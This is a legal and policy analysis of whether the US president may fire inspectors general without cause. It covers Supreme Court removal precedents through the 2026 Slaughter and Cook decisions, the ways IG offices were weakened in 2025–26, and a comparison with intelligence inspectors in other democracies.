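Goldsmith thinks Trump broke the statute but probably acted lawfully, because the notice rule is probably invalid. He sees the demand for a "substantive rationale" as a weak form of for-cause protection, because the president must have some reason and write it down before removing an IG. The Supreme Court has allowed Congress to protect certain inferior officers, who answer to another official below the president, if they have limited duties and no power over policy or administration. Goldsmith accepts that IGs are probably inferior officers, but he doubts that they fit this exception because they serve indefinitely, choose their own investigations and may look at anything their agency does.

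He is much more confident about the limits on acting IGs. The president's power to remove officials follows from his power to appoint them, but his power to name temporary officials rests on his duty to see that the laws are carried out. The Justice Department has accepted since the 1860s that Congress can regulate temporary appointments, and in 1994 its lawyers wrote that the president "may not act in the face of congressional prohibition".

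The dismissed IGs and their supporters answer that the notice rule regulates what the president tells Congress and when, and leaves him free to remove any IG for any reason he is willing to state. Garvey concluded in 2021 that Congress could probably go further and give most IGs for-cause protection, though he warned that the Supreme Court's approach was still changing. Reyes called the constitutional question "a close call under the best of circumstances" and wrote that IGs "do not fit cleanly" into either class of officer. She also described the precedents that limit presidential removals as standing on "thin—and rapidly melting—ice".

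The duty to explain a removal seems easier to defend than the duty to wait 30 days before carrying it out. An explanation causes the president some embarrassment, but a waiting period keeps an official in office for a month after the president has decided to remove them. Goldsmith notes that even traditional for-cause laws don't usually impose such a delay. If a court struck down only the waiting period, the law would return roughly to its 1978 form, which required the president to give reasons but not advance notice.

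Supporters of such limits got some encouragement in October 2026 from the ruling in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*. Furman (2026) rejected the government's claim that the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution let it dismiss a federal prosecutor without the cause, notice and hearing that Congress had required. But the attorney general appoints such prosecutors, while the president appoints IGs like Storch. The prosecutors are more comparable to IGs appointed by an agency's head, such as the one at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

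### What Congress did about it

Many members of Congress objected to the dismissals, mostly by letter. Grassley and Richard Durbin, the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Trump for his reasons and for the names of the acting IGs, according to FEDagent's *Congress Ask for Answers on Inspectors General Firings*. A group of senators filed a brief supporting the dismissed IGs, and Senator Cantwell's office published it. House Democrats wrote to Trump the day after the emails. In August 2025, Representative Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, and his colleagues wrote to 24 agencies about what they called an effort to "dismantle oversight" (Garcia 2025).

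Republicans, who controlled both chambers, reacted mildly. Grassley said there "may be good reason the IGs were fired", though he noted that Trump had not given the notice the law requires. Rand Paul, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for IGs, thought many of them needed replacing and said only that there might be a process to follow. Grassley had held up nominees over the removals of 2009 and 2020. This time the Senate confirmed replacements for some of the IGs who were still suing to get their jobs back, and Congress has not amended the removal section of the 1978 Act since.

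## Can Congress forbid the president to fire an inspector general without cause?

Congress probably cannot forbid the president to fire an IG without cause if the president appoints that IG. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, and much of its reasoning would apply to IGs. But the case concerned principal officers, who have no supervisor below the president. Most IGs are probably inferior officers, and older decisions let Congress protect some inferior officers. Congress has a better chance of protecting an IG whom a department head appoints. It can also protect its own investigators, as long as they only investigate and report.

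Under the Constitution, the president nominates principal officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint inferior officers. The only removal procedure in the Constitution is impeachment, so the rest of the law on removal comes from practice and court decisions.

### The naval engineer, the postmaster and the commissioner

*United States v. Perkins* (1886) concerned a young naval engineer whom the secretary of the navy had discharged because the navy no longer needed him. Under a statute, naval officers could lose their posts in peacetime only by sentence of a court-martial. The Court ruled for the engineer, holding that when Congress lets a department head appoint inferior officers, it may restrict their removal "as it deems best for the public interest" (quoted in Bednar 2026, *Slaughter's Silence*). A department head has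 no constitutional power to hire or fire, only the power Congress grants, so Congress can attach conditions to it.

In 1920 President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which a statute required. The Court upheld the dismissal in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that the president must see that the laws are carried out, can't do it alone, and so must be able to remove assistants for whom he can no longer take responsibility. Taft accepted *Perkins* but limited it to officers whom department heads appoint.

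Nine years later the Court made a large exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, though the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court unanimously upheld that limit, reasoning that FTC members did not exercise the president's power because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. The duties it called legislative included investigating and reporting for Congress, which closely resembles an IG's job.

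### Congress can't keep the power for itself

Three decisions prevent Congress from hiring and firing officials who carry out the law, though it might want that power over IGs if the president can't be trusted to dismiss them only for good reasons.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court held that congressional leaders could not appoint members of the Federal Election Commission because the commission enforced the law, including by suing people. But the Court accepted that officials chosen by Congress could gather and report information. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) ended the legislative veto, which had let a single chamber cancel an executive decision. An IG's report can therefore inform a committee, but the committee can't order the agency to act on it.

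*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, who later testified about the CIA's IG. A 1985 budget law had him calculate spending cuts that the president then had to make. Congress could remove Bowsher by joint resolution, and the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, because that official would have to obey Congress to keep the job. GAO kept its auditing work, which did not raise the same problem.

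### How the exception shrank

*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) is the best precedent for protecting an IG from being fired without cause. After Watergate, Congress had created independent counsels to investigate and prosecute senior executive officials. A panel of judges appointed them, and the attorney general could remove them only for good cause. The Court upheld the arrangement 7 to 1. It considered the counsel an inferior officer with limited duties and a temporary job. The test it applied was whether the limit on removal kept the president from doing his own job, and it found that the limit did not, because the attorney general could still dismiss a counsel who misbehaved.

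Nine years later, *Edmond v. United States* (1997) defined an inferior officer more simply, as someone whose work is directed and supervised at some level by officials whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The officers in that case were judges on the Coast Guard's criminal appeals court, whose decisions a higher court could reverse.

The later decisions all went against Congress:

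- *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned a board that oversees auditing firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission could remove its members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove the commissioners only for cause. Two layers of protection left him unable to hold anybody responsible.
- *Seila Law* (2020) struck down for-cause protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Court recognized just two exceptions to the president's power, one for expert commissions and another for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority.
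- *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) did the same for the director of the agency that regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies Congress created. The agency's defender argued that it had less power than the consumer bureau and did not regulate purely private companies. The Court thought neither difference mattered.

### Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he gave no cause that met the statute's requirement and wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, won in the lower courts, which were bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court reversed, 6 to 3.

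Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person so that voters know whom to blame. Officers below the president use his power, and he can't answer for them unless he can remove them. Roberts relied heavily on the debates of 1789, when the First Congress created the first departments and, on his reading, accepted that the president already had the power of removal. He wrote that nothing remained of *Humphrey's Executor* except its remark about agencies that exercise no executive power, and that the Court overruled anything more that might be left of the case.

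Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution never mentions such a power and that Congress and presidents had been creating protected commissions since 1887. She read *Myers* as deciding only that the Senate could not demand a veto over removals. She also thought the majority had valued only accountability to the president, when impartiality and continuity matter too. Joseph Story, an early justice, had feared that an unlimited removal power would turn officials into "mere tools and creatures of the president".

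Her argument describes the danger to an IG well, but it lost, and Roberts's reply to Slaughter is awkward for dual reporting. Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor* when it built independent agencies. Roberts answered that officials protected from the president often become more subservient to Congress, and he did not count that as a legitimate interest. Members of Congress who want an informant inside an agency want something close to what he objected to.

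### Cook

The same day, the Court let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. The law lets presidents remove Federal Reserve governors only "for cause".

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) was narrow. A district judge had issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that kept Cook in office until the case was decided. After an appeals court declined to suspend the order, the government asked the Supreme Court to do so. The justices refused by 5 to 4, holding that the government was unlikely to win because Trump had not given Cook the notice and chance to respond that the statute required. They left it to the lower courts to decide whether the allegations were true and whether Trump could eventually remove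 her for cause.

The majority held that for-cause protection for the governors is constitutional, although the government had not disputed it. Roberts relied on history, arguing that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the national bank that the First Congress chartered in 1791, whose directors did not answer to the president. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

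IGs might be able to claim a historical exception of their own. The service thinks the Court may look for similar founding-era examples in later cases. The closest is probably the Comptroller of the Treasury, who reviewed the government's accounts. James Madison said in 1789 that there might be strong reasons why an officer with such duties should not serve at the president's pleasure, and the dissenters in *Slaughter* quoted him. But Roberts pointed out that Madison proposed a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President". Madison's proposal is therefore weak support for barring the president from firing an IG without cause.

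*Cook* is more useful on remedies. The Court confirmed that judges may keep a dismissed official in office during a lawsuit if the official otherwise qualifies for an injunction. IGs would still have to show that their dismissal was probably unlawful and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. The IGs in *Storch v. Hegseth* had failed to show such harm. The Court also based a right to notice and a hearing on the combination of a fixed term and removal only for cause, but presidentially appointed IGs have neither a fixed term nor for-cause protection.

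### Is an inspector general a principal officer?

If IGs are principal officers, *Slaughter* probably means Congress can't forbid the president to fire them without cause, unless they exercise no executive power. The case for calling them principal officers is that an agency's head ordinarily can't stop an IG's inquiry, edit the IG's reports to Congress or dismiss an IG whom the president appointed. Under *Edmond*, someone must direct and supervise an inferior officer's work, and an agency head who can neither stop an IG's work nor dismiss the IG has little power to do either. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court objected that no superior could review patent judges' decisions, and it solved the problem by giving their director that power.

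The opposing argument is that an IG's limited power makes the IG an inferior officer. The patent judges could cancel a company's patent, but an IG can only recommend changes to what the government does, and the agency's head may reject every recommendation. An IG also covers only one agency and may not run its programs, which seems to fit *Seila Law*'s description of an inferior officer with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. The independent counsel in *Morrison* counted as an inferior officer despite having the power to put people on trial.

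Controlling a report is a small power compared with controlling a program, so IGs are probably inferior rather than principal officers, though Judge Reyes thought they fit neither class cleanly.

The IGs of classified agencies have the best claim to be inferior officers, because the officials above them can block an inquiry on national security grounds. That power makes the IGs less independent in their daily work, but it also shows that an official below the president supervises them. If Congress strengthened an IG by removing that power, it would weaken the constitutional argument for protecting the IG from dismissal.

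### Is auditing the government an executive power?

Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate "against private parties". His examples were issuing binding rules, deciding cases against businesses and suing in federal court. An IG can't do any of these and mostly examines the government itself.

A passage near the end of the opinion also helps them. Roberts noted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. He cited *Buckley*'s distinction between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply assist Congress. An IG's lawyer could argue that the quoted phrase describes an IG's work. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join that part of the opinion, but the other five justices in the majority did.

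The president's lawyers would have several replies. Elsewhere in the same opinion, Roberts described investigative powers as "quintessentially executive". IGs also do act against private parties, since they can subpoena contractors and others outside the government, and many employ criminal investigators. *Collins* had already rejected the idea that an agency needs less presidential control because it doesn't regulate purely private companies. Finding out whether officials obey the law is also arguably part of the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

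The best argument against protecting inspectors general from dismissal without cause is that they work inside the executive branch. The Supreme Court said that Congress may establish independent agencies to help with its own functions but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". Congress deliberately put the inspector general inside the department, with a right to its files. It would be hard to persuade this Court that an official who gets those files as part of the executive branch belongs to Congress when the president wants to fire them.

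The government therefore has the stronger argument about IGs as they exist now. An official who only inspected and reported, with no subpoenas or criminal investigators, would have a stronger case for protection from removal, but would also be less able to investigate a contractor.

### Does appointment by the president rule out protection?

If IGs are inferior officers who exercise some executive power, a ban on firing them without cause would need to fall under the exception in *Perkins* or the one in *Morrison*. But a department head appointed the engineer in *Perkins* and judges appointed the counsel in *Morrison*, whereas the president appoints the IGs of the CIA, the NSA and the intelligence community.

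*Myers* is a serious obstacle because Frank Myers was an inferior officer whom the president had appointed with the Senate's consent. Taft explained that Congress could have let the postmaster general appoint Myers and then restricted his removal. Since it had not, the president's own constitutional power to remove him applied. Taft even doubted that Congress could restrict the removal of inferior officers whom the president appoints alone, though he left that question open. The reasoning in *Perkins* also fails here, because Congress does not grant the president his power and so cannot attach conditions to it.

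Defenders of removal protection can answer that Congress involved the president and the Senate to get better IGs. Congress could lawfully let the DNI appoint the IC IG and protect the IC IG from dismissal, so it seems strange that a more demanding appointment process should make the IC IG less secure. *Seila Law* described its exception by the officer's duties and did not mention who made the appointment. Story, whom Roberts quoted with approval, limited the lesson of 1789 to offices whose appointment Congress could not delegate. Congress can delegate the appointment of any inferior officer, whether or not it has done so.

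This argument is respectable but looks weaker than it did when Garvey wrote in 2021. The dissenters in *Slaughter* needed to read *Myers* narrowly, and the majority called their treatment of that case "shabby".

### Who is a "subordinate"?

The majority in *Slaughter* did not say whether its rule covers inferior officers. Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove "subordinates who exercise the President's power", a phrase that could describe almost anyone in the executive branch. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this language was "extraordinarily broad".

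Bednar, who studies the federal workforce, nevertheless thinks the soundest reading of the ruling limits it to principal officers. The Court had agreed to decide whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, which concerned only such officers, and the majority never cited *Perkins*. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, described the holding in his concurrence as one about principal officers. Roberts also wrote that the Court was not determining "the fate of officials not before us".

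In several earlier removal cases, the justices expressly said that they were not casting doubt on inferior officers or the civil service. Bednar is troubled that they did not say so this time, even though Sotomayor raised the point and the government had admitted at the hearing that its reasoning applied to inferior officers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) identifies two remaining questions: whether Congress can still limit the removal of an inferior officer whom a department head appoints, and whether the president can bypass the department head and dismiss that officer himself.

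Cases about immigration judges may partly answer the question. These judges work for the Justice Department and are appointed by the attorney general, so *Perkins* should cover them if it covers anyone. Bednar listed disputes over their removal among the cases pending in the federal courts at the end of June 2026. Dismissed federal employees generally have to start at the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose decisions usually go on appeal to the Federal Circuit, and the board had already held that it could not constitutionally apply the civil service law to certain employees. A judgment that the attorney general may dismiss immigration judges at will would weaken the case of any IG who relied on *Perkins*. The IG could still point out that immigration judges have much more power over private individuals than an IG does, because they decide whether people may stay in the country.

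Judge Furman's October 2026 ruling for the prosecutor Maurene Comey, issued after *Slaughter*, supports the opposite conclusion. But he is a trial judge, and higher courts may disagree.

### Reasons, delays and grounds

People debating how to protect IGs often confuse three kinds of rule. If a president wants to dismiss an IG for an embarrassing report, a duty to give reasons means he must write to Congress, but he can dismiss the IG the same day. Under a waiting period, he must keep the IG for another 30 days. Under a limit on permissible grounds, he can't dismiss the IG unless he finds something like neglect of duty or misconduct.

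IGs whom the president appoints have the first two protections but have never had the third, a limit on the grounds for firing them. *Slaughter* struck down a limit of that kind, so it does not directly decide whether the first two protections are valid.

A duty to give reasons should survive a constitutional challenge. The president still chooses whom to dismiss and when, and even an explanation such as "I disagree with his priorities" gives Congress something to respond to. The 2022 requirement for detailed reasons is riskier, because it would begin to limit the president's grounds for dismissal if a judge could reject his stated reason as too weak and undo the firing. Courts could avoid that problem by checking only that he gave a reason.

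The 30-day waiting period is more vulnerable. Roberts quoted Madison's view that Congress has no right to "diminish or modify" the president's removal power, and a delay modifies it. Slaughter had argued that Congress could require "certain processes" for removal as well as certain causes, and the Court rejected her general test of reasonableness. Roberts also wrote that Congress may not "saddle" a president with people he can't work with.

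The argument for the delay is that it lasts only a month, leaves the decision to the president, and gives Congress time to object. No court has ruled on whether it is constitutional. The current Supreme Court seems somewhat more likely to strike it down than to uphold it, at least for IGs whom the president appoints.

### The prospects, by who appoints the inspector general

| Who appoints the IG | Would for-cause protection survive? |
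|---|---|
| The president, with the Senate's consent | Probably not |
| A department head | More likely than not if the head does the dismissing, but uncertain if the president does |
| A court | Probably in the lower courts, but doubtful in the Supreme Court |
| Congress or one of its own agencies | Very likely, if the IG only investigates and reports |

**The president.** An IG in this group would have to win several arguments in a row to uphold a removal limit, and *Myers* is a precedent against the last one. Congress would not put the office itself at risk by trying, however, because the Court usually strikes out an unconstitutional removal limit and leaves the rest of the law in place. A failed attempt should therefore return the IG to the present legal position.

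*Perkins* is still the law, and it closely fits IGs appointed by a department head. The governors of the Postal Service already appoint its IG for seven years and can remove the IG only for cause, with at least seven governors agreeing in writing. The governors have for-cause protection themselves, which creates the double layer that the Supreme Court struck down in *Free Enterprise Fund*. If *Slaughter* has ended the governors' protection, the IG's may now be easier to defend.

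For constitutional purposes, though, a "department" can't be part of a larger one. The Defense Intelligence Agency belongs to the Defense Department, so its director is probably not a department head. To rely on *Perkins* there, Congress should let the secretary of defense appoint the agency's IG. The CIA's director and the DNI probably do qualify as department heads, but the drawback of letting them appoint IGs is that they would choose who investigates them.

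One option is to have **a court** appoint the IG. Lower courts must follow *Morrison* until the Supreme Court overrules it, and an IG has less power than an independent counsel had. But an IG can examine a whole agency for years, while the counsel took one case at a time. *Morrison* also warned against giving courts appointments that don't suit their ordinary work, and choosing an auditor for a spy agency might be one. In *Slaughter*, the Court approvingly quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in *Morrison*, which suggests that *Morrison* may not survive.

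*Slaughter* expressly lets Congress have independent agencies to assist it, and the president has no evident claim to dismiss their investigators. The heads or boards of these agencies appoint their IGs. But the boundary between Congress's agencies and the president's is disputed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government has tried to remove the Register of Copyrights, who works at the Library of Congress, and the Supreme Court let her stay during her lawsuit without ruling on the merits. An investigator who worked only for Congress would be the hardest for a president to dismiss, but *Buckley* and *Bowsher* would limit that person to gathering information. The president could also treat the investigator as an outsider and refuse access to the files.

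## How can an inspector general be weakened without being fired?

An agency's head can put a trusted aide in the IG's office, withhold records or discourage complaints. A president can choose a friendly IG, withhold money or leave the post empty. Officials did all of this in 2025 and 2026. By law, a president must explain a dismissal to Congress in detail, but most of these other measures require much less explanation, and Congress may learn of them only if someone in the IG's office speaks up.

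### An adviser who answered to the director

On May 9, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the IC IG's office, according to Whistleblower Aid (2026). Kirk had co-written part of Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) complained in a letter to Tamara Johnson, the acting IC IG, that Kirk attended the office's meetings but reported to Gabbard. The committee had heard about him from the IGs' umbrella body, which saw "significant independence issues".

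By law, the IC IG has the final say over the office's permanent staff and appoints its counsel. The acting counsel asked about the legal basis for Kirk's appointment. Forty-eight hours later, Gabbard decided to dismiss her, according to a letter from four Democrats in Congress that Senator Warner's office (2025) published. Gabbard claimed that Johnson had agreed, but Johnson denied it and told the congressional committees that Gabbard's actions were "contrary to law".

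An adviser in Kirk's position could learn who had complained about the DNI and what investigators planned to ask. When he arrived, the complaint about Gabbard that later stalled in her office had already been partly filed. House Democrats had also asked the IC IG in April to investigate officials' use of Signal, which involved Gabbard. No public evidence shows that Kirk interfered with either matter, but employees who knew whom he worked for had a reason to keep quiet.

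Gabbard's press secretary, Olivia Coleman, said Kirk was part of the transition team and had found "overwhelming and intentional politicization" among the IC IG's staff. His official biography on ODNI's *Chief Operating Officer* page describes the job as leading "business transformation and personnel reforms". Gabbard put a subordinate in an office that might have to investigate her. If the staff were partisan, she had good reason to act, but she could have taken her evidence to the intelligence committees or asked the president to nominate a new IG.

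Kirk later moved to the Interior Department's IG office, and in August 2026 Trump nominated him to lead it (*Trump nominates loyalist to office that would oversee Reflecting Pool review*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A White House spokesperson praised Kirk's "loyalty to the rule of law". Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump had dismissed as Interior's IG, asked whether putting a political operative in an IG's office creates a "structural conflict", regardless of Kirk's ability or intentions (*Statement on the Reported Placement of Political Operative Inside DOI OIG*, 2026).

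### An inspector general from the director's staff

Christopher Fox, the next IC IG, had been a senior adviser to Gabbard and had run her office handling declassification and public records requests. He could therefore receive complaints about his former boss or his own recent work. In ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Welcomes Chris Fox as Intelligence Community Inspector General* (2025), Gabbard emphasized his nearly two decades in national security.

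Some Democrats accepted Fox. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved him 13 to 4, with Warner in favor, according to its *Results of Committee Executive Business Meeting* (2025). The full Senate confirmed him that October in a package of more than 100 nominees, so senators did not vote on him separately. One senator who opposed the package noted in the Congressional Record (2025) that they would have supported Fox in a separate vote.

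In his answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Pre-Hearing Questions for Mr. Christopher Fox* (2025), Fox wrote that the DNI could not order the IC IG to open a particular inquiry or dictate its result. But he thought the IC IG's discretionary work should be "supportive of the DNI's priorities, where appropriate". If a senior official tried to block an inquiry, Fox would first try to settle the matter informally, then go to the DNI's general counsel, the official's own agency and finally the DNI. He would tell Congress only if these steps failed.

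That is a sensible way to resolve a misunderstanding, but it also gives an uncooperative agency several chances to stall. The IC IG's requests about the Gabbard complaint had already been with the DNI's lawyers for months.

The evidence on Fox's performance is mixed. His office forwarded none of the seven urgent-concern complaints it received in the six months to March 2026. But it publicly criticized delays in getting records and asked Congress for more power, which a docile office probably would not have done.

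### What a friendly inspector general can leave out

The most detailed account of an IG telling Congress less concerns the Department of Veterans Affairs, where Cheryl Mason was the secretary's senior adviser before she became IG. It appears in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, an August 2026 investigation by the Washington news outlet NOTUS. NOTUS relied heavily on anonymous employees, but it also obtained draft reports, and Mason confirmed several of the changes it described.

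Mason's office used to publish early alerts about especially worrying problems. She ended them after the office of the secretary, Doug Collins, said they distracted his senior staff. She told NOTUS that the alerts were burdensome and had little impact. She also cut whole sections about the loss of primary care doctors from at least one report because she considered them outside its scope, and she called medical staff's concerns about shortages "hearsay".

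Congress also lost its advance notice of reports. The office used to tell the veterans' committees a week ahead and offer a briefing on any report that wasn't routine. Mason now briefs them only when a report comes out, and only if members ask. Employees told NOTUS that Mason had said Collins requested the change. Mason said that she passes his concerns to her staff but makes the final decisions herself.

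An IG may legitimately narrow a report or drop a product that nobody uses. But Mason made these choices after hearing from the department she was auditing. Congress can't ask about a section it doesn't know existed, and in a classified agency, leaked drafts would be much less likely to reveal such a cut.

NOTUS reported that the Labor Department's new IG, former Republican congressman Anthony D'Esposito, dismissed the career official in charge of investigations soon after arriving. That official had been leading an inquiry into the secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, who has since left office. The report on her had not appeared by August, and D'Esposito's office did not comment. Broadwater (2026) found in *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* that other new IGs have shifted their attention from their own agencies to alleged fraud in the states.

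### Hegseth's rules for complaints

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced changes to his department's complaint system on September 30, 2025, while its IG was still investigating his own use of Signal. He told generals and admirals that people had "weaponized" the system. He promised to end frivolous, anonymous and repeat complaints, and long investigations that hold up careers.

He had a point about the delays, which CIA officers had also complained about in 2007. But employees of small secret programs need anonymity most because they are easy to identify. If they stay silent, the IG may have nothing to investigate or report to Congress. Newhouse (2025) reports in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties thought the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowers.

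The effect is hard to measure because unfiled complaints leave no record. A drop in complaints could also mean that fewer people were filing frivolous ones, as Hegseth intended.

### Money, empty posts and closed databases

At the start of October 2025, Russell Vought's White House budget office withheld funding from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, the IGs' umbrella body. According to CBPP (2025), a left-leaning budget research group, the council's website went down, along with more than two dozen IG websites it ran that told whistleblowers where to go. The budget office defended the decision by accusing IGs of corruption and partisanship.

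The cut saved little money, because the council gets most of its funding from the IGs' own offices. In 2019 about 70 IGs used the council to object together to the handling of the Ukraine complaint, and in 2025 the council told Congress about Kirk. Without it, an IG under pressure would have to speak up alone. But the council survived the cut, and by March 2026 its executive director was promoting its new annual report.

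Most of the posts that Trump emptied in January 2025 stayed vacant for over eight months, and the Interior Department's for about 18. The 2022 act limits who can serve as an acting IG, but acting IGs can still feel insecure. One senior official told NOTUS that they were "scared to death to do anything". Brian Harrison, the acting IG at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, told employees at a town hall that Congress had wanted IGs to be "the strong right arm of the secretary".

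An agency can also weaken an IG who keeps the job by denying access to records. Joseph Cuffari, the Department of Homeland Security's IG, was one of the few IGs Trump did not fire. In March 2026 he told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office by revoking or refusing access to at least eight databases, Pasternak reports. One held counterintelligence records from the department's intelligence office. Cuffari said the obstruction was impeding a criminal investigation "with national security implications". A month earlier, the department's general counsel had asked for a list of his open cases and suggested that the secretary could shut them down.

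William Pulte, who ran the federal housing finance agency, reportedly bypassed his IG. According to Pasternak, he sent accusations of mortgage fraud against Trump's opponents to the Justice Department without first giving them to the IG, a step ethics rules required. Trump later made Pulte the temporary DNI after Gabbard resigned, so for several weeks an official accused of bypassing his previous IG supervised the IC IG. Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026) reports that the Senate confirmed Clayton as the permanent successor on July 28, 2026.

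### Fewer people and fewer reports

The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) compares cabinet department IGs before and after the dismissals. The table combines its figures with Pasternak's staffing counts.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department IG's staff | 1,874 (2024) | 1,616 (2026), down 14% |
| Homeland Security IG's staff | 795 (2024) | 700 (2026), down 12% |
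| Average cabinet IG's staff | December 2024 level | Down 19% by May 2026 |
| Audit reports | 2020–2024 average | Down 15% in the half-year to March 2026 |
| Investigative reports | 2020–2024 average | Down 25% in the same half-year |
| Time to publish a semiannual report | 53 days (2020–2024 average) | 106 days for the half-year to September 2025 |

The staff cuts probably explain part of the decline in output. The Treasury, Education and Housing IGs lost the largest shares of their staff, between 25 and 31 percent, and the number of investigative reports from each fell by more than half. But output fell in the same half-year as the government shutdown of late 2025, which would have slowed the work under any president. The shutdown also delayed the semiannual reports, which on average now come out as quickly as they did before.

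Inspectors general still identified nearly $66 billion in potential savings in fiscal 2025, according to the council's annual report, cited in The National Law Review's *Strengthening Accountability* (2026). But that fiscal year included almost four months before the dismissals, and many of the audits behind the figure had probably begun earlier.

Neither set of figures shows whether IGs leave out damaging findings, which matters most to Congress. If an IG deletes a damaging section, the report still counts as one report. The Partnership's comparison also covers only cabinet departments, so it leaves out the CIA's IG and the IC IG.

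### The case for more control

IGs can be partisan, slow or abusive, and their reports can ruin a career, so someone has to be able to correct an IG. The council's Integrity Committee, which investigates misconduct by IGs and their senior staff, has done this badly.

GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (June 2026) reports that from October 2020 to March 2025 the committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations. Many of the complaints may have deserved no attention, but one employee decided which were frivolous, without the check by a lawyer that the committee's policy required.

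GAO examined five of the investigations closely. The law allows 150 days for an investigation, after which the committee must keep Congress informed of the delay. The quickest of the five took 427 days and the slowest took 1,246. Congress did not receive 10 of the 73 updates it was due. In two cases the investigators thought an official had behaved improperly, but the committee disagreed and did not explain why in its final report. The five cases were not a random sample, so they may not be typical. The council accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

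Republicans on the House Oversight Committee (2026) responded that they might take these investigations away from the council. A House bill, H.R. 9725, would abolish the council. Nonprofits oppose the bill in CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026). NOTUS reports that some of the council's duties would pass to the White House budget office. If those include misconduct cases, the president's staff would be judging the people who audit his administration. The present arrangement is also awkward, because Mason now chairs the council.

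GAO's findings justify reform, but the measures of 2025 made the problem harder to fix. The committee blamed its delays partly on trouble finding IG offices willing to lend investigators, and those offices now have fewer people. The administration also withheld funding from the council, which pays for the committee.

### Reports that an inspector general has to write

An IG whom Trump appointed has nevertheless embarrassed him. In September 2026 Platte Moring, the Defense Department's IG, and two other IGs published a report on the war with Iran. *Inspectors General Live!* (Goldsmith 2026) notes that Hegseth had denied that the war was causing a munitions shortage, while the IGs reported "strategic inventory shortfalls". The IGs also put the war's cost at $33.4 billion by late June.

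Goldsmith's explanation is that Congress required the report. By statute, IGs must report every quarter on overseas military operations that last more than 60 days. In 2019, Trump had told his acting defense secretary to stop such reports, but Glenn Fine, then the acting IG, replied that he was legally required to publish them and continued to do so.

Most of the losses described above involved work that an IG could choose not to do, such as early alerts, briefings and many investigations. Congress would notice if a required quarterly report did not arrive. Hegseth could have tried to block Moring's report on national security grounds, but he and Moring would both have had to tell Congress.

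## How do other democracies protect their intelligence inspectors?

In Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United Kingdom, the head of government cannot dismiss the main intelligence inspector at will, and in New Zealand and the United Kingdom dismissal normally requires a vote in parliament. All four countries give their inspectors strong rights to see secret files. But these inspectors report mainly to ministers, and in every country except Canada a minister can cut material from the inspector's annual report before parliament receives it. None of these rules protects an office from being abolished, and Canada abolished one in 2012.

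Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Britain each have an oversight office that sits outside the agencies it inspects and covers several of them. In Australia and New Zealand, this is the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. Canada has the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, a board of four to seven members. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge whose office also approves surveillance warrants, so the commissioner partly oversees a system that he or she helps to run.

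The governor-general in the table represents the king and almost always acts on ministers' advice.

| Country | Who appoints | Say for parliament or the opposition | Term | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Governor-general | Prime minister must consult the opposition leader | Up to five years, with two appointments at most | By the governor-general, for misbehaviour, incapacity or a few other grounds such as bankruptcy |
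| New Zealand | Governor-general, on the House of Representatives' recommendation | Prime minister must consult parliament's intelligence committee before the House decides | Up to five years, renewable once for up to three | By the governor-general at the House's request, for incapacity, bankruptcy, neglect of duty, misconduct or lack of a security clearance |
| Canada | Cabinet, on the prime minister's recommendation | Prime minister must consult the opposition leader and other party leaders in both chambers | Up to five years, renewable once | By the cabinet, for cause |
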